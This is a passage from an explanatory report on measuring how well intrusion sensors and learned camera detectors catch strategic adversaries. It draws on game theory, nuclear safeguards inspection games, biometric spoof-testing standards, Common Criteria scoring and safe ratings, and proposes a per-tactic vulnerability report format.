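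Take the sensor that detects tactics A, B and C 99%, 97% and 40% of the time. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an intruder knows the weakness, and that any other intruder picks blindly. Of 1,000 imaginary intruders, 300 choose C because they know about it, and the other 700 split evenly among the three tactics. The detection probability is then

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.787 ≈ 0.67

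This is a weighted average, like the 97% from the performance test, but the weights now describe intruders instead of the testers' schedule, and they are much harder to check. If the analyst had put the chance of an informed intruder at 10%, the answer would have been 75%, and at 60% it would have been 55%. More walk tests can't show which estimate of that chance is right. Banks and colleagues say that the probabilities of the opponent's actions are the hardest quantity to obtain in practice.

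The intruder may also be trying to predict what the site will do. Consider a different sensor, with two settings and two tactics that an intruder can use against it:

| | Tactic A | Tactic B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Setting 2 | 60% | 90% |

Against an intruder who tosses a coin to choose between A and B, setting 2 is slightly better, with an average detection probability of 75% compared with 72.5% for setting 1. An intruder who expects the site to reason this way uses A, which setting 2 detects only 60% of the time. A site that anticipates this switches to setting 1, which detects A 95% of the time. But an intruder who anticipates that switch uses B, and the detection probability drops to 50%.

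Banks and colleagues call this level-k thinking, where k is the number of steps. They report that people in empirical studies rarely go beyond the second level, except in highly structured games such as chess. In this example, a site that relied on that finding would choose setting 1 and report 95%. But people who spend months planning an attack on a nuclear site may think harder than people in an experiment, and an intruder who learns the setting doesn't need to reason about it.

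### The dispute over attack probabilities

Analysts of terrorism often calculate risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times the damage. The method comes from nuclear safety, where engineers multiply the frequency of an initial fault by the probability that it leads to an accident. Norman Rasmussen, one of the method's pioneers in nuclear safety, told nuclear materials managers in 1976 that he did not believe it could quantify security risks. *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, a Sandia presentation (Wyss, 2022), quotes him and explains that attacks lack properties such as randomness.

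Wyss lists what an estimate of the attack probability has to cover. Some group has to exist, want the outcome, find a weakness, obtain the tools and skills, and accept the costs and the risk of failure. It also has to prefer this target to every other opportunity it knows of. Any of these can change quickly, and attackers may move to another site if one improves its security. Wyss therefore considers such estimates unsuitable for long-term decisions but accepts them in the short term, when intelligence about a particular threat helps to decide where to put extra protection.

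The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviews a US government model from 2006. According to the National Academies, the council's parent organisation, the model assessed the deliberate release of each of 28 biological agents. The reviewers object that it treated some of the terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. This objection applies to the choice of weapon and method as well as to the decision to attack, so it also concerns q(t).

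Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of attack probabilities. They argue that any probability, whether of an earthquake or an attack, expresses a degree of belief based on what the analyst currently knows, and that the analyst can estimate it again if the defences change. They admit that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans.

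The best argument for putting numbers on such judgements is that decision-makers use them anyway, often in vague words. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department understood something much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A number would at least have exposed the disagreement. A detection probability of 97% with unstated weights likewise conceals a belief about intruders that somebody might want to challenge.

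### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply to Ezell and colleagues with small invented examples. In one, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may not work. The attacker uses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would prove correct.

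Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can do research. In another example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and the defender can protect heavily against one or partly against both. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender puts all the protection there. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. With Brown and Cox's figures, protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting partly against both saves 576,000. An intruder who can study a copy of a learned detector before approaching the fence has the same kind of advantage.

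The condition "if it occurs" can also obscure the attacker's choice of when to act. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Suppose a sensor detects 60% of attempts in fog and 95% in clear weather, and one night in ten is foggy. It detects 91.5% of intruders who pick a night at random, but only 60% of those who wait for fog. A detection probability assumes an attempt, so it avoids the objections to estimating P(attempt), but it still depends on whether the intruder is willing to wait for better conditions.

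Past results can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox give these invented success rates for two types of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% of 1,100 | 11% of 1,011 |
| Elite | 50% of 1,000 | 91% of 11 |
| Ordinary | 5% of 100 | 10% of 1,000 |

Both groups succeed more often with B, and A looks four times as dangerous in the first row only because nearly all the elite attackers used it. If the defender strengthens the protection against A and the elite attackers move to B, their success rate rises from 50% to 91%. A red team's log could have the same flaw if the best testers all preferred one tactic. Evaluators can avoid this by assigning testers to tactics at random, or at least by recording which tester tried which tactic.

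Ezell objected in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) reply that analysts can't take account of knowledge that terrorists have and analysts lack. This is true of a tactic that nobody on the defender's side has thought of. But an analyst who knows about tactic C can estimate the probability that the intruder knows about it too, as in the 67% example. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, and object mainly to analyses that don't.

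They also cite Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that expert probability judgements about political and military events are slightly less useful than random guesses. This is a serious problem for estimating P(attempt), but it is less clear that it applies to judging whether an intruder will walk or crawl.

Their own remedy is robust optimisation. The analyst states a range of probabilities that the evidence can't rule out, called an uncertainty set, and chooses the action with the best result under the least favourable of them. In the example with two settings, suppose the analyst can defend only the claim that at least 60% of intruders will use tactic A. Setting 1 then detects at least

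0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

of them. This takes less knowledge than a single value for q(t), but somebody still has to justify the 60%.

### Ranking attacks by difficulty

Wyss would drop the attack probability and rank scenarios by their difficulty and the damage they would do. Harder attacks require more capable adversaries, so a manager can ask whether even the easiest attacks are hard enough to deter the groups of concern. His criteria for difficulty include the number and training of the people involved, any help from insiders, the rarity of the tools, and the stealth, ingenuity and coordination required. In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues had already proposed measuring computer security by the attacker's effort.

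The ranking helps managers decide where to spend money. If a site blocks a hard attack but leaves open an easier one with worse consequences, it may be no more secure than before. A manager with five sites can compare the easiest attack on each and improve the weakest site first. These decisions don't require a forecast of who will attack. Ezell and colleagues make a similar point when they say that experts find it easier to compare two attacks by technical difficulty than to give either an absolute probability.

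Wyss calls difficulty a property of the target and says it changes more slowly and predictably than the likelihood of attack. Both claims seem plausible for an assault that needs twenty trained people and rare explosives, but less so for a weakness in a learned detector. Such a weakness may take months of computing to find but very little skill to use, so the attack is hard only until somebody publishes the weakness. The ranking of attacks by difficulty can also differ between adversaries, since an attack that is difficult for an outsider may be trivial for an insider who knows which detector the site uses.

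A difficulty rank also can't replace the detection probability in a path analysis. If guards need four minutes to arrive, the site has to know how often an alarm will give them those four minutes, and it can't work that out from a rank of "hard". The ranking is more useful for choosing which tactics to test.

### A guarantee through random settings

A defender who chooses settings at random can get a detection probability that doesn't depend on beliefs about the adversary. With the two settings above, a site that always uses setting 1 can guarantee only 50%, because the intruder may use tactic B. Always using setting 2 guarantees 60%, the highest guarantee any fixed setting gives.

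Now suppose the site uses setting 1 with probability x and setting 2 otherwise, and draws again for each period. Its detection probabilities are

against A: 0.95x + 0.60(1 − x) = 0.60 + 0.35x

against B: 0.50x + 0.90(1 − x) = 0.90 − 0.40x

As x increases, the detection probability rises against A and falls against B. The lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at x = 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, when both are 74%. By using setting 1 at random 40% of the time, the site gains 14 percentage points over the best fixed setting with the same sensor.

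The intruder can do no better by randomising too. An intruder who uses A with probability 0.533 faces a 74% chance of detection under either setting, so the site can't get above 74% against that intruder. This agreement between the two calculations is an example of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In any game with finitely many options where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best result one side can guarantee by randomising equals the lowest the other side can hold it to, and this figure is called the game value.

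The theorem also connects the guarantee to the analyst's beliefs about intruders. An analyst who is sure that intruders use A more than 53.3% of the time will choose setting 1, and one who is sure that they use it less often will choose setting 2. Both will expect a detection probability above 74%. The game value is cautious but not arbitrary, because it is the detection probability the analyst would expect under the least favourable belief.

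The caution has a cost if the analyst has good information. Suppose that 90% of intruders really do use tactic A:

| Share of time on setting 1 | Guaranteed against any intruder | Expected if 90% use A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 63% |
| 40% | 74% | 74% |
| 70% | 62% | 82% |
| 100% | 50% | 90.5% |

The 70% mix is a reasonable compromise. Its guarantee is still higher than that of the best fixed setting, and it detects 82% of intruders if the belief is right.

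### Conditions on the guarantee

The 74% holds only if the adversary can't find out which setting the site has drawn. An adversary who does find out uses B against setting 1 and A against setting 2, and the detection probability is

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.56

which is worse than leaving the sensor on setting 2 permanently. If the adversary can also wait for setting 1, it falls to 50%. The odds themselves need no secrecy, since the calculation assumes that the adversary knows them. A site could publish its 40% and keep only the daily draw secret, although an insider in the control room might still see the result.

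The list of tactics also has to be complete. Suppose setting 1 detects a third tactic 30% of the time and setting 2 detects it 40% of the time. The 40% mix then guarantees only 36% detection, and no mix can guarantee more than 40%. Learned detectors could easily face such a tactic. A site might choose at random between two models, but an intruder who expected this could prepare for both, much as the thermal camera researchers designed clothing to work against several detectors at once.

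The figures in the table also have to be right. Each comes from trials, and "tactic A" may cover many speeds and postures with different detection probabilities. If the site enters lower bounds, the calculated game value is also a lower bound, because higher detection probabilities can't make a given mix worse. But with four bounds at 95% confidence each, the chance that all four are correct could be as low as 80%. To be 95% confident in the game value, testers would need 98.75% confidence in each entry.

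A site doesn't need to choose between settings if it can run both at once and respond to an alarm from either. If their misses are independent, it then detects 98% of attempts with A and 95% with B. Randomising is useful when the site can't run both, for instance because a camera can point in only one direction at a time, or because running both would cause too many nuisance alarms.

### Many adversaries, many targets

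Wyss argues that game theory is poorly suited to security risk when there are many adversaries and many targets. He cites practical and mathematical problems with games of many players, and the large uncertainties about rare attacks with extreme consequences. The objection is strong for a national programme that has to divide its budget among hundreds of sites, because a game-theoretic model would need information on how each group values each target, how the groups learn from one another, and which sites they would turn to if one site improved its security.

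For a single sensor, the site needs only a detection probability for each setting and tactic. The number of groups that might attack doesn't matter, as long as the list includes every tactic they could use. Their interest in other targets affects whether they come to this fence, but the 74% applies to any group that does.

This also answers several complaints about game theory from supporters of adversarial risk analysis. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) criticises the assumption that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Banks and colleagues add that real people don't behave as the theory predicts, and that a game can have several equilibria, meaning combinations of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own choice. These are good reasons not to use an equilibrium as a forecast, but the 74% is a minimum detection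 probability, which holds even if the intruder is irrational or cares more about speed than about being seen. Their complaint that game theory tends to give pessimistic and expensive answers still applies, as the table of mixes showed.

Larger models account only for the adversary choices that their designers include. In *Adversarial Path Planning for Optimal CCTV Surveillance*, Salman, Shaaban and colleagues use game-theoretic ideas to place cameras at a hypothetical nuclear plant. They report that, in simulations of the plant and its intruders, detection accuracy rises from 85% to 98% with 40% fewer cameras. The model varies the intruders' routes, so the 98% is not evidence of how well the cameras would detect someone who takes an ordinary route in clothing that they handle badly.

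### Inspection games and nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The adversary is the operator of the facility, or the state behind it, and can decide what to take and how to hide it, so researchers in this field have defined detection probability against a strategic opponent from the start. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious attempts at this to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of inspections.

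An ordinary statistical test compares a normal situation with a fixed alternative, such as a machine that has gone out of adjustment. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) extends this to an inspected party that behaves strategically. In this approach, the violator picks the alternative that the test is least likely to detect, and the inspector picks the test with this in mind.

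In material accountancy, inspectors compare the material that should be in a plant with what they measure. The problem separates into two games. The first covers how a violator would divert material and which test the inspector should use. One side's gain in this game is the other's loss, and the game determines the detection probability. The second covers whether the operator violates the rules at all, and depends on gains, penalties and the losses from false alarms. Game theorists can therefore calculate a detection probability without first estimating the probability of a violation. The violation probability is the counterpart of the attack probability, which Wyss considers too uncertain for long-term decisions.

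The second game shows how much detection is enough to deter a violation. Let d be the state's gain from an undetected violation and b its loss from a detected one. With no false alarms, Avenhaus finds that the state does better to obey the rules if the detection probability is above

d / (b + d)

If an adversary's gain from success is three times the loss from being caught, the detection probability needed to deter them is 75%. If the loss is nine times the gain, 10% is enough. A site could apply the same reasoning to intruders, but it would need to know how they value success and arrest, and someone willing to die may not care about arrest.

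False alarms make deterrence harder because they harm both sides. If the state always obeyed, the inspector would prefer not to inspect, and the state would then be tempted to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this by committing to an announced policy that includes how many false alarms it will accept. If the inspector sets that number correctly, obeying becomes the state's best response. Like the fence operator with the 40% mix, the inspector can reveal the policy without weakening it.

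### Sampling plans

Inspectors can't measure every item in a large store, so they check a random sample. The usual calculation starts from the amount of material that a violator would need. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and the inspectors want to detect the removal of 8 kg, the amount that the IAEA treats as significant. A violator who takes whole contents has to empty four containers. If the inspectors check n containers at random, the chance that they miss all four is about

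(1 − n/200)⁴

For a 50% detection probability they need to check 32 containers, and for 90% they need 87.

This figure doesn't depend on which containers the violator chooses, because the inspectors draw the sample at random and every set of four is equally likely to be missed. The calculation assumes that the violator has to act before the draw and can't return material to the selected containers afterwards.

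The violator can still choose how much to take from each container. Suppose someone removes half a kilogram from each of 16 containers instead of emptying four. A sample of 32 will almost certainly include at least one of the 16, but a quick measurement may not show that a quarter of the contents is missing. If the measurement detects such a shortfall only 10% of the time, the overall detection probability is about 23%, compared with 50% for the emptied containers. Inspectors therefore have to plan for both ways of taking the material, combining quick checks of many containers with precise measurements of a few. They can claim only the lowest detection probability across all the ways of taking the material.

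These calculations are possible because the inspectors know a good deal about the adversary's options. The store holds a known number of containers, the violator has to remove a known amount, and the instruments have measured error rates. A site has no comparable list of everything an intruder might wear or do in front of a camera.

### Random checks in practice

Avenhaus also compares a simple inspection game with results from ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In the model, a passenger either pays the fare or risks a fine, and the operator chooses how often to check. The best checking rate is the fare divided by the fine, because a passenger then loses as much on average by dodging the fare as by paying it. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, the operator should check one passenger in twenty.

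The model also predicts that just enough passengers will dodge the fare that their fines cover the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus says that Munich's actual checking rate, fare and fine roughly satisfied the formula. But in 1997 the city's treasurer complained that the inspectors were recovering only about half of what they cost.

Avenhaus suggests two explanations. Regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check, so for them the checks were not random. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel. He does not measure either effect, and the passengers may have been more honest than the model assumes. Still, a guard patrol on a random schedule would not be random to an intruder who could see from outside the fence when the guards set off.

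## What should a vulnerability assessment report in place of a single figure?

Like nuclear safeguards inspectors, testers of face recognition systems, computer products and safes have to deal with opponents who choose their own methods. Each field reports its results in its own way, and none relies on a single average.

### Spoofing tests in biometrics

Someone can try to fool a face recognition system by holding up a photograph or wearing a mask. Many systems therefore include a spoof detector, often a learned one, which decides whether the camera is looking at a real, undisguised face. The international standard for testing these detectors, number 30107-3, is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). Testers who follow it calculate a separate miss rate for each kind of spoof. To summarise a group of kinds of similar difficulty, they report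 the rate for the kind that succeeded most often:

summary miss rate = max (misses with kind k / attempts with kind k), over all k in the group

The standard's introduction has an example of two systems that face ten kinds of spoof. The first always detects nine kinds and never detects the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of every kind. An attacker who learns about the tenth kind can get past the first system every time, so the second is more secure. Ranking the systems by their highest miss rate, which is 100% for the first and 15% for the second, gives the correct order. ISO/IEC adds that the first system would be better if something else kept attackers from using the tenth kind.

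Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For 27 of them, the tests included people trying to avoid recognition. With false detections limited to 1% of genuine images, the lowest miss rate any algorithm achieved ranged from 0% for protective face masks to 62% for a kind of spoof that NIST does not name. That kind made up only 3% of the spoof images. A hypothetical algorithm that matched the best result on every kind would miss about 10% of the spoof images overall, and a reader could not infer the 62% from that average.

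The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of tests on finished products. In the first, DHS recorded each product's highest miss rate across phones and kinds of spoof, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. DHS tested six products that asked the user to interact with the camera, each on two types of phone. Ten of the 12 product and phone combinations met the limit for the simplest class of spoofs, but only six met it for the two harder classes. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one product missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, although the median was 2%.

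Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that in the second round, in 2025, only one of the 12 products that judged a face without the user's help met the limit on missed spoofs. That product missed 1.7% of spoofs and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. The rejection rate matters because a detector can catch every spoof by rejecting everyone. In the first round, interactive products wrongly rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users.

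DHS also tested how often face matching software accepts the wrong person. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system's error rate in 2025 was about 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim than when testers paired people at random. The earlier round had found a factor of ten. An impostor needs no technical skill to choose a similar victim, and a test with random pairs would barely reflect the effect of that choice.

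Reporting by kind also has weaknesses. Somebody has to decide what counts as one kind, and a broad category can hide a variant that the detector misses more often. NIST tested photographs and screens in two versions, and the lowest miss rate was 0.9% for one version and 6% for the other. ISO/IEC estimates that current materials alone would allow tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results would still not apply to a new material.

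The highest of several measured miss rates also tends to be too high when each comes from few trials. Suppose a detector misses 5% of each of ten kinds of spoof, and testers try each kind 20 times. There is a 54% chance that the detector will miss at least one kind three or more times, which gives a measured rate of 15% or higher. The highest rate may also be too low, because NIST used only kinds already described in the public literature. An attacker who designs a spoof for one particular algorithm may do better than any of them.

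### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international framework for certifying the security of computer products, and governments use it to recognise one another's evaluations. Evaluators look for vulnerabilities, try to exploit them, and score how demanding each attack is. In version 3.1 of the method, they add up points for five factors: the time the attack takes, the attackers' expertise, their knowledge of the product, their access to it, and their equipment.

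Suppose an attack on a camera's software takes an expert (6 points) a month (4), with design information that the maker shares only with partners (3), easy access to a copy (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 18, which the method classes as "moderate". A product passes at a given level if every exploitable attack the evaluators found scores above the range that the level requires it to resist. The result depends on the lowest-scoring attack, regardless of how often attackers choose it.

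If the expert then publishes the method with working software, a competent user (3) with easy access (1) and ordinary equipment needs less than a day. The total falls to 4, or "basic", although the camera hasn't changed. Wyss's ranking of attacks by difficulty has the same weakness. Some schemes for smart cards partly address it by scoring how hard an attack is to discover separately from how hard it is to repeat.

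The points are also a convention. Nobody has shown that a month of work and specialised equipment are equally hard to obtain, although each adds 4 points. The score also doesn't include a success rate, so an attack that works one time in ten may get the same score as one that always works. For spoof detectors, ISO/IEC (2020) includes both maximum error rates for the tests and a separate rating of vulnerabilities.

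### Safes

Safe makers report how long a safe resists attack. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if its door and front resist a skilled team for 15 minutes with a listed set of hand and power tools. The clock runs only while the tools are working on the safe. The team studies the design first and attacks wherever it expects to get through fastest. TL-30 requires 30 minutes against a longer list of tools, and other ratings add torches or explosives.

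The European standard EN 1143-1 also accounts for how demanding the tools are. Testers multiply the minutes of work by a coefficient for the tool, add a fixed value for bringing it, and grade the safe by the attack with the lowest total. For a hypothetical tool with a coefficient of 5 and a fixed value of 20, ten minutes of work would score 70.

A buyer can see at once the assumptions behind a safe's rating, but not those behind "97% detection". But the rating doesn't cover tools that are not on the list, and somebody has to update the list as better tools go on sale. The lock has separate tests, so a safe with a strong body may have a lock that opens more easily. The testers also attack only a few samples, and a more practised team might be faster.

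### Nuclear guidance

Like the safe testers, the IAEA defines a barrier's delay time as the time needed to defeat it with a specific set of tools, which should match those the adversary is assumed to have in the design basis threat. But the IAEA asks for the average time over several tests, while a safe's rating depends on the fastest attack. The average may overstate the delay against an adversary who can practise.

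For sensors, the same guidance recommends performance tests with every defeat method and tactic in the design basis threat. But it describes detection probability as a percentage with a confidence level, and doesn't require the tactic to be listed. A site can therefore test ten tactics and still enter one number in its data library. The guidance doesn't prohibit a separate entry for each tactic, and it already treats a barrier as having a different delay time for each set of tools.

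The IAEA also wants sites to revise their library of defeat methods continually to reflect changes in equipment and in the design basis threat. For a learned detector, a software update should count as a change of equipment, because a retrained model may have new weaknesses even if the camera is the same. A newly published attack should also prompt a revision, since it changes what an adversary of a given skill can do, even if the site's equipment and design basis threat stay the same.

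None of the guidance's example test plans is specifically for a learned detector. The clearest sign of the NRC's position is that it wanted a vulnerability assessment of Deliberate Motion Analytics despite the good test results. NIST and DHS already publish results for learned detectors tested against people who try to fool them, so US agencies have a model to follow, though it comes from identity checks rather than from detecting intruders at fences.

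### A sample report

In this imaginary example, a camera with a learned detector monitors a fence. Testers make 60 complete crossings with each of six tactics on a test bed that resembles the site. A crossing counts as detected only if the camera raises an alarm and an operator, who has not been told what to expect, correctly assesses the alarm. The figures are invented, except for those in the last column, which are calculated from the counts.

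| Tactic | Detected | Measured rate | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, clear day | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% |
| Crawling, clear day | 59 of 60 | 98% | 92% |
| Walking, foggy night | 55 of 60 | 92% | 83% |
| Appearance chosen from public information | 52 of 60 | 87% | 77% |
| Appearance chosen with a purchased copy | 30 of 60 | 50% | 39% |
| Appearance chosen with full knowledge of the model | 24 of 60 | 40% | 29% |

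A routine performance test would probably stop after the third row. Pooled, those three rows give 174 detections in 180 crossings, or 97%. The rest of the report would say how the testers arrived at the other rows and how far a reader can rely on them:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Software version, alarm threshold and alarm rule, with 0.8 nuisance alarms per day in the zone at these settings |
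| Lowest value found | 40% measured, at least 29% at 95% confidence, from fresh trials after the search ended |
| Search effort | Four people for 320 working hours in total, plus 900 hours of computing |
| Discoveries | One weakness after 60 hours and a second, unrelated one after 290 |
| Knowledge assumed | Public documents, then a purchased copy, then the model itself and a briefing from its developers |
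| Not tried | Snow, two intruders at once, tampering with the camera's data, chosen appearance combined with crawling |
| Valid until | The next change of software, lens or threshold, or the publication of a relevant new attack |

The nuisance alarm rate has to be measured at the same settings as the detection rates. Otherwise a manufacturer could lower the threshold for the test crossings and raise it for the month when nuisance alarms are counted.

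The 29% is a lower bound, at 95% confidence, on the worst case across the six tactics in the table. It does not cover any other tactic. The confidence stays at 95% even though each of the six bounds could be wrong, because the lowest bound can be too high only if the bound for the truly worst tactic is also too high, and that happens at most 5% of the time. A site that plans for the worst row can therefore use the 95% bounds as they are, but an evaluator who wanted all six to be right at once would need a higher confidence level for each.

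For tactics outside the table, a reader has to look at how the search went. The team found the second weakness after 290 of 320 hours, so it was still making discoveries near the end, and another month might well have produced a third. If both weaknesses had turned up in the first week, the long stretch without another would have been mildly reassuring. But the earlier calculation with 400 hours showed that even a search that finds nothing rules out much less than its length suggests.

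The rows for different levels of knowledge help the site decide what to protect. In this example, most of the loss occurs when the attacker goes from having public documents to having a purchased copy, which lowers the measured detection rate from 87% to 50%. Access to the model and a briefing lower it by only another ten points. The site would therefore benefit much more from hiding which product it bought than from hiding the model's internals, as long as nobody can recognise the camera from outside the fence.

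### The effect on a site

Suppose the site has this camera at the fence and another of the same model at the building door, and that an alarm from either gives the guards enough time. A path analysis needs the chance that at least one of them detects the intruder:

| Assumption | Detected at least once | Missed, per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 97% each, independent misses | 99.9% | about 1 |
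| 40% each, independent misses | 64% | 360 |
| 40% each, both fail together | 40% | 600 |

The last row is the natural concern if the intruder wears the same clothes at both cameras and both cameras run the same software. The second camera then adds nothing against this tactic, although it may still help against others.

Testers can measure where a site falls between the last two rows. If p₁ is the first layer's detection probability and r is the chance that the second layer detects an intruder whom the first has missed, the chance of at least one detection is

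p₁ + (1 − p₁) × r

In the sample report, the camera missed 36 of 60 crossings by testers with full knowledge. Suppose they walk on to the second camera each time, and it detects 5 of those 36. Together the two cameras detect 29 of 60, or 48%. If the second layer is a radar instead and detects 32 of the 36, the total is 56 of 60, or 93%. Separate tests of the two layers could not show this difference, because r depends on which attempts got past the first. An assessment should report r for its worst tactics whenever a site relies on two layers.

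The NIST results suggest that different algorithms don't always fail on the same spoofs. When Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combination did better than the best single algorithm on most kinds of evasion, but the spoofs were not designed to fool all four at once.

### Pass marks

A regulator who has to approve or reject a camera can still use a table of six rows and a list of omissions, because a pass mark can apply to the row with the worst result as easily as to an average. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies ways of logging in without a password, has done something close to this. A draft revision recorded in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2018) required a product to let through less than 50% of every kind of spoof tested, and less than 20% of most kinds. A later revision introduced limits of 15% and 7% for two levels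 of certification, according to the history in the group's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025).

A pass mark for every tactic needs more trials than it seems to. To show 90% detection at 95% confidence takes 29 crossings without a miss, so ten tactics take 290. A camera that really detects 99% of attempts with each tactic has a chance of only

0.99²⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05

of getting through all of them, and the regulator would reject nearly every good camera. If the plan allows two misses per tactic, it needs 61 crossings for the same confidence, and the same camera passes all ten tactics 79% of the time. The price is 610 crossings instead of 290.

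A learned camera may also fail any reasonable pass mark on the full-knowledge row. The regulator could then apply the mark to all the layers combined for that tactic, so that the site could pass by adding a radar. It could also set a lower mark for tactics that require inside knowledge to prepare. To do that, it would have to judge which adversaries the site must stop, but a single pass mark also depends on such a judgement, without stating it.

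A pass mark also gives the operator a reason to prefer a weak red team, since the site could lose its licence if the team finds a vulnerability. The regulator would need to choose the team itself, or at least set a minimum search effort and test the team's skill by planting weaknesses for it to find.

### Secrecy

A report that lists the tactics a camera misses would help an intruder. The IAEA wants evaluators to decide how confidential the results will be while they are still planning the tests, and descriptions of successful tactics belong in a restricted annex. Miss rates can be published without describing the methods. NIST published them for all nine kinds of spoof but described only the three that several developers' algorithms detected well. It identified the other six by number, so a reader can learn that every algorithm missed at least 62% of one kind without learning what it is.

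Under this arrangement, outsiders can't judge whether an unnamed tactic is realistic, and an adversary who sees only a 40% figure can still infer that a search would be worthwhile. A nuclear site could show the figures only to the regulator and to whoever does its path analysis, and publish only which pass marks it met and how much effort went into the search.

Withholding product names can also give buyers a misleading view of the results. DHS publishes its results under code names, and Biometric Update could identify two of the best products because their makers had identified themselves. A buyer who relied on these announcements would hear mostly about successes. Regulators in other countries would have the same problem if nuclear operators chose which assessments to mention.

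### Tactics missing from the list

No list of tactics is complete, and ISO/IEC concedes that finding a representative set of spoofs may be impossible. A single percentage also comes from an incomplete list, but a reader can't see which tactics were on that list. The site can at least use the entry for what the testers did not try to decide where to look next. That entry can't include tactics that nobody has thought of, and a long table may look more thorough than it is.

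Evaluators can get some idea of how a detector copes with unfamiliar tactics by keeping some of their defeat methods from its developers. NIST initially planned not to name any of its spoofs, partly to discourage developers from tuning their algorithms to specific attacks. Suppose evaluators have ten defeat methods and give seven to a camera's manufacturer. If the finished camera detects 95% of attempts with those seven and 60% with the other three, the developers have probably fixed individual weaknesses without making the camera more robust in general, and the 60% is the better guide to how it will perform against a new method. The three methods can be used this way only once, because the manufacturer can fix those weaknesses too after seeing the results.
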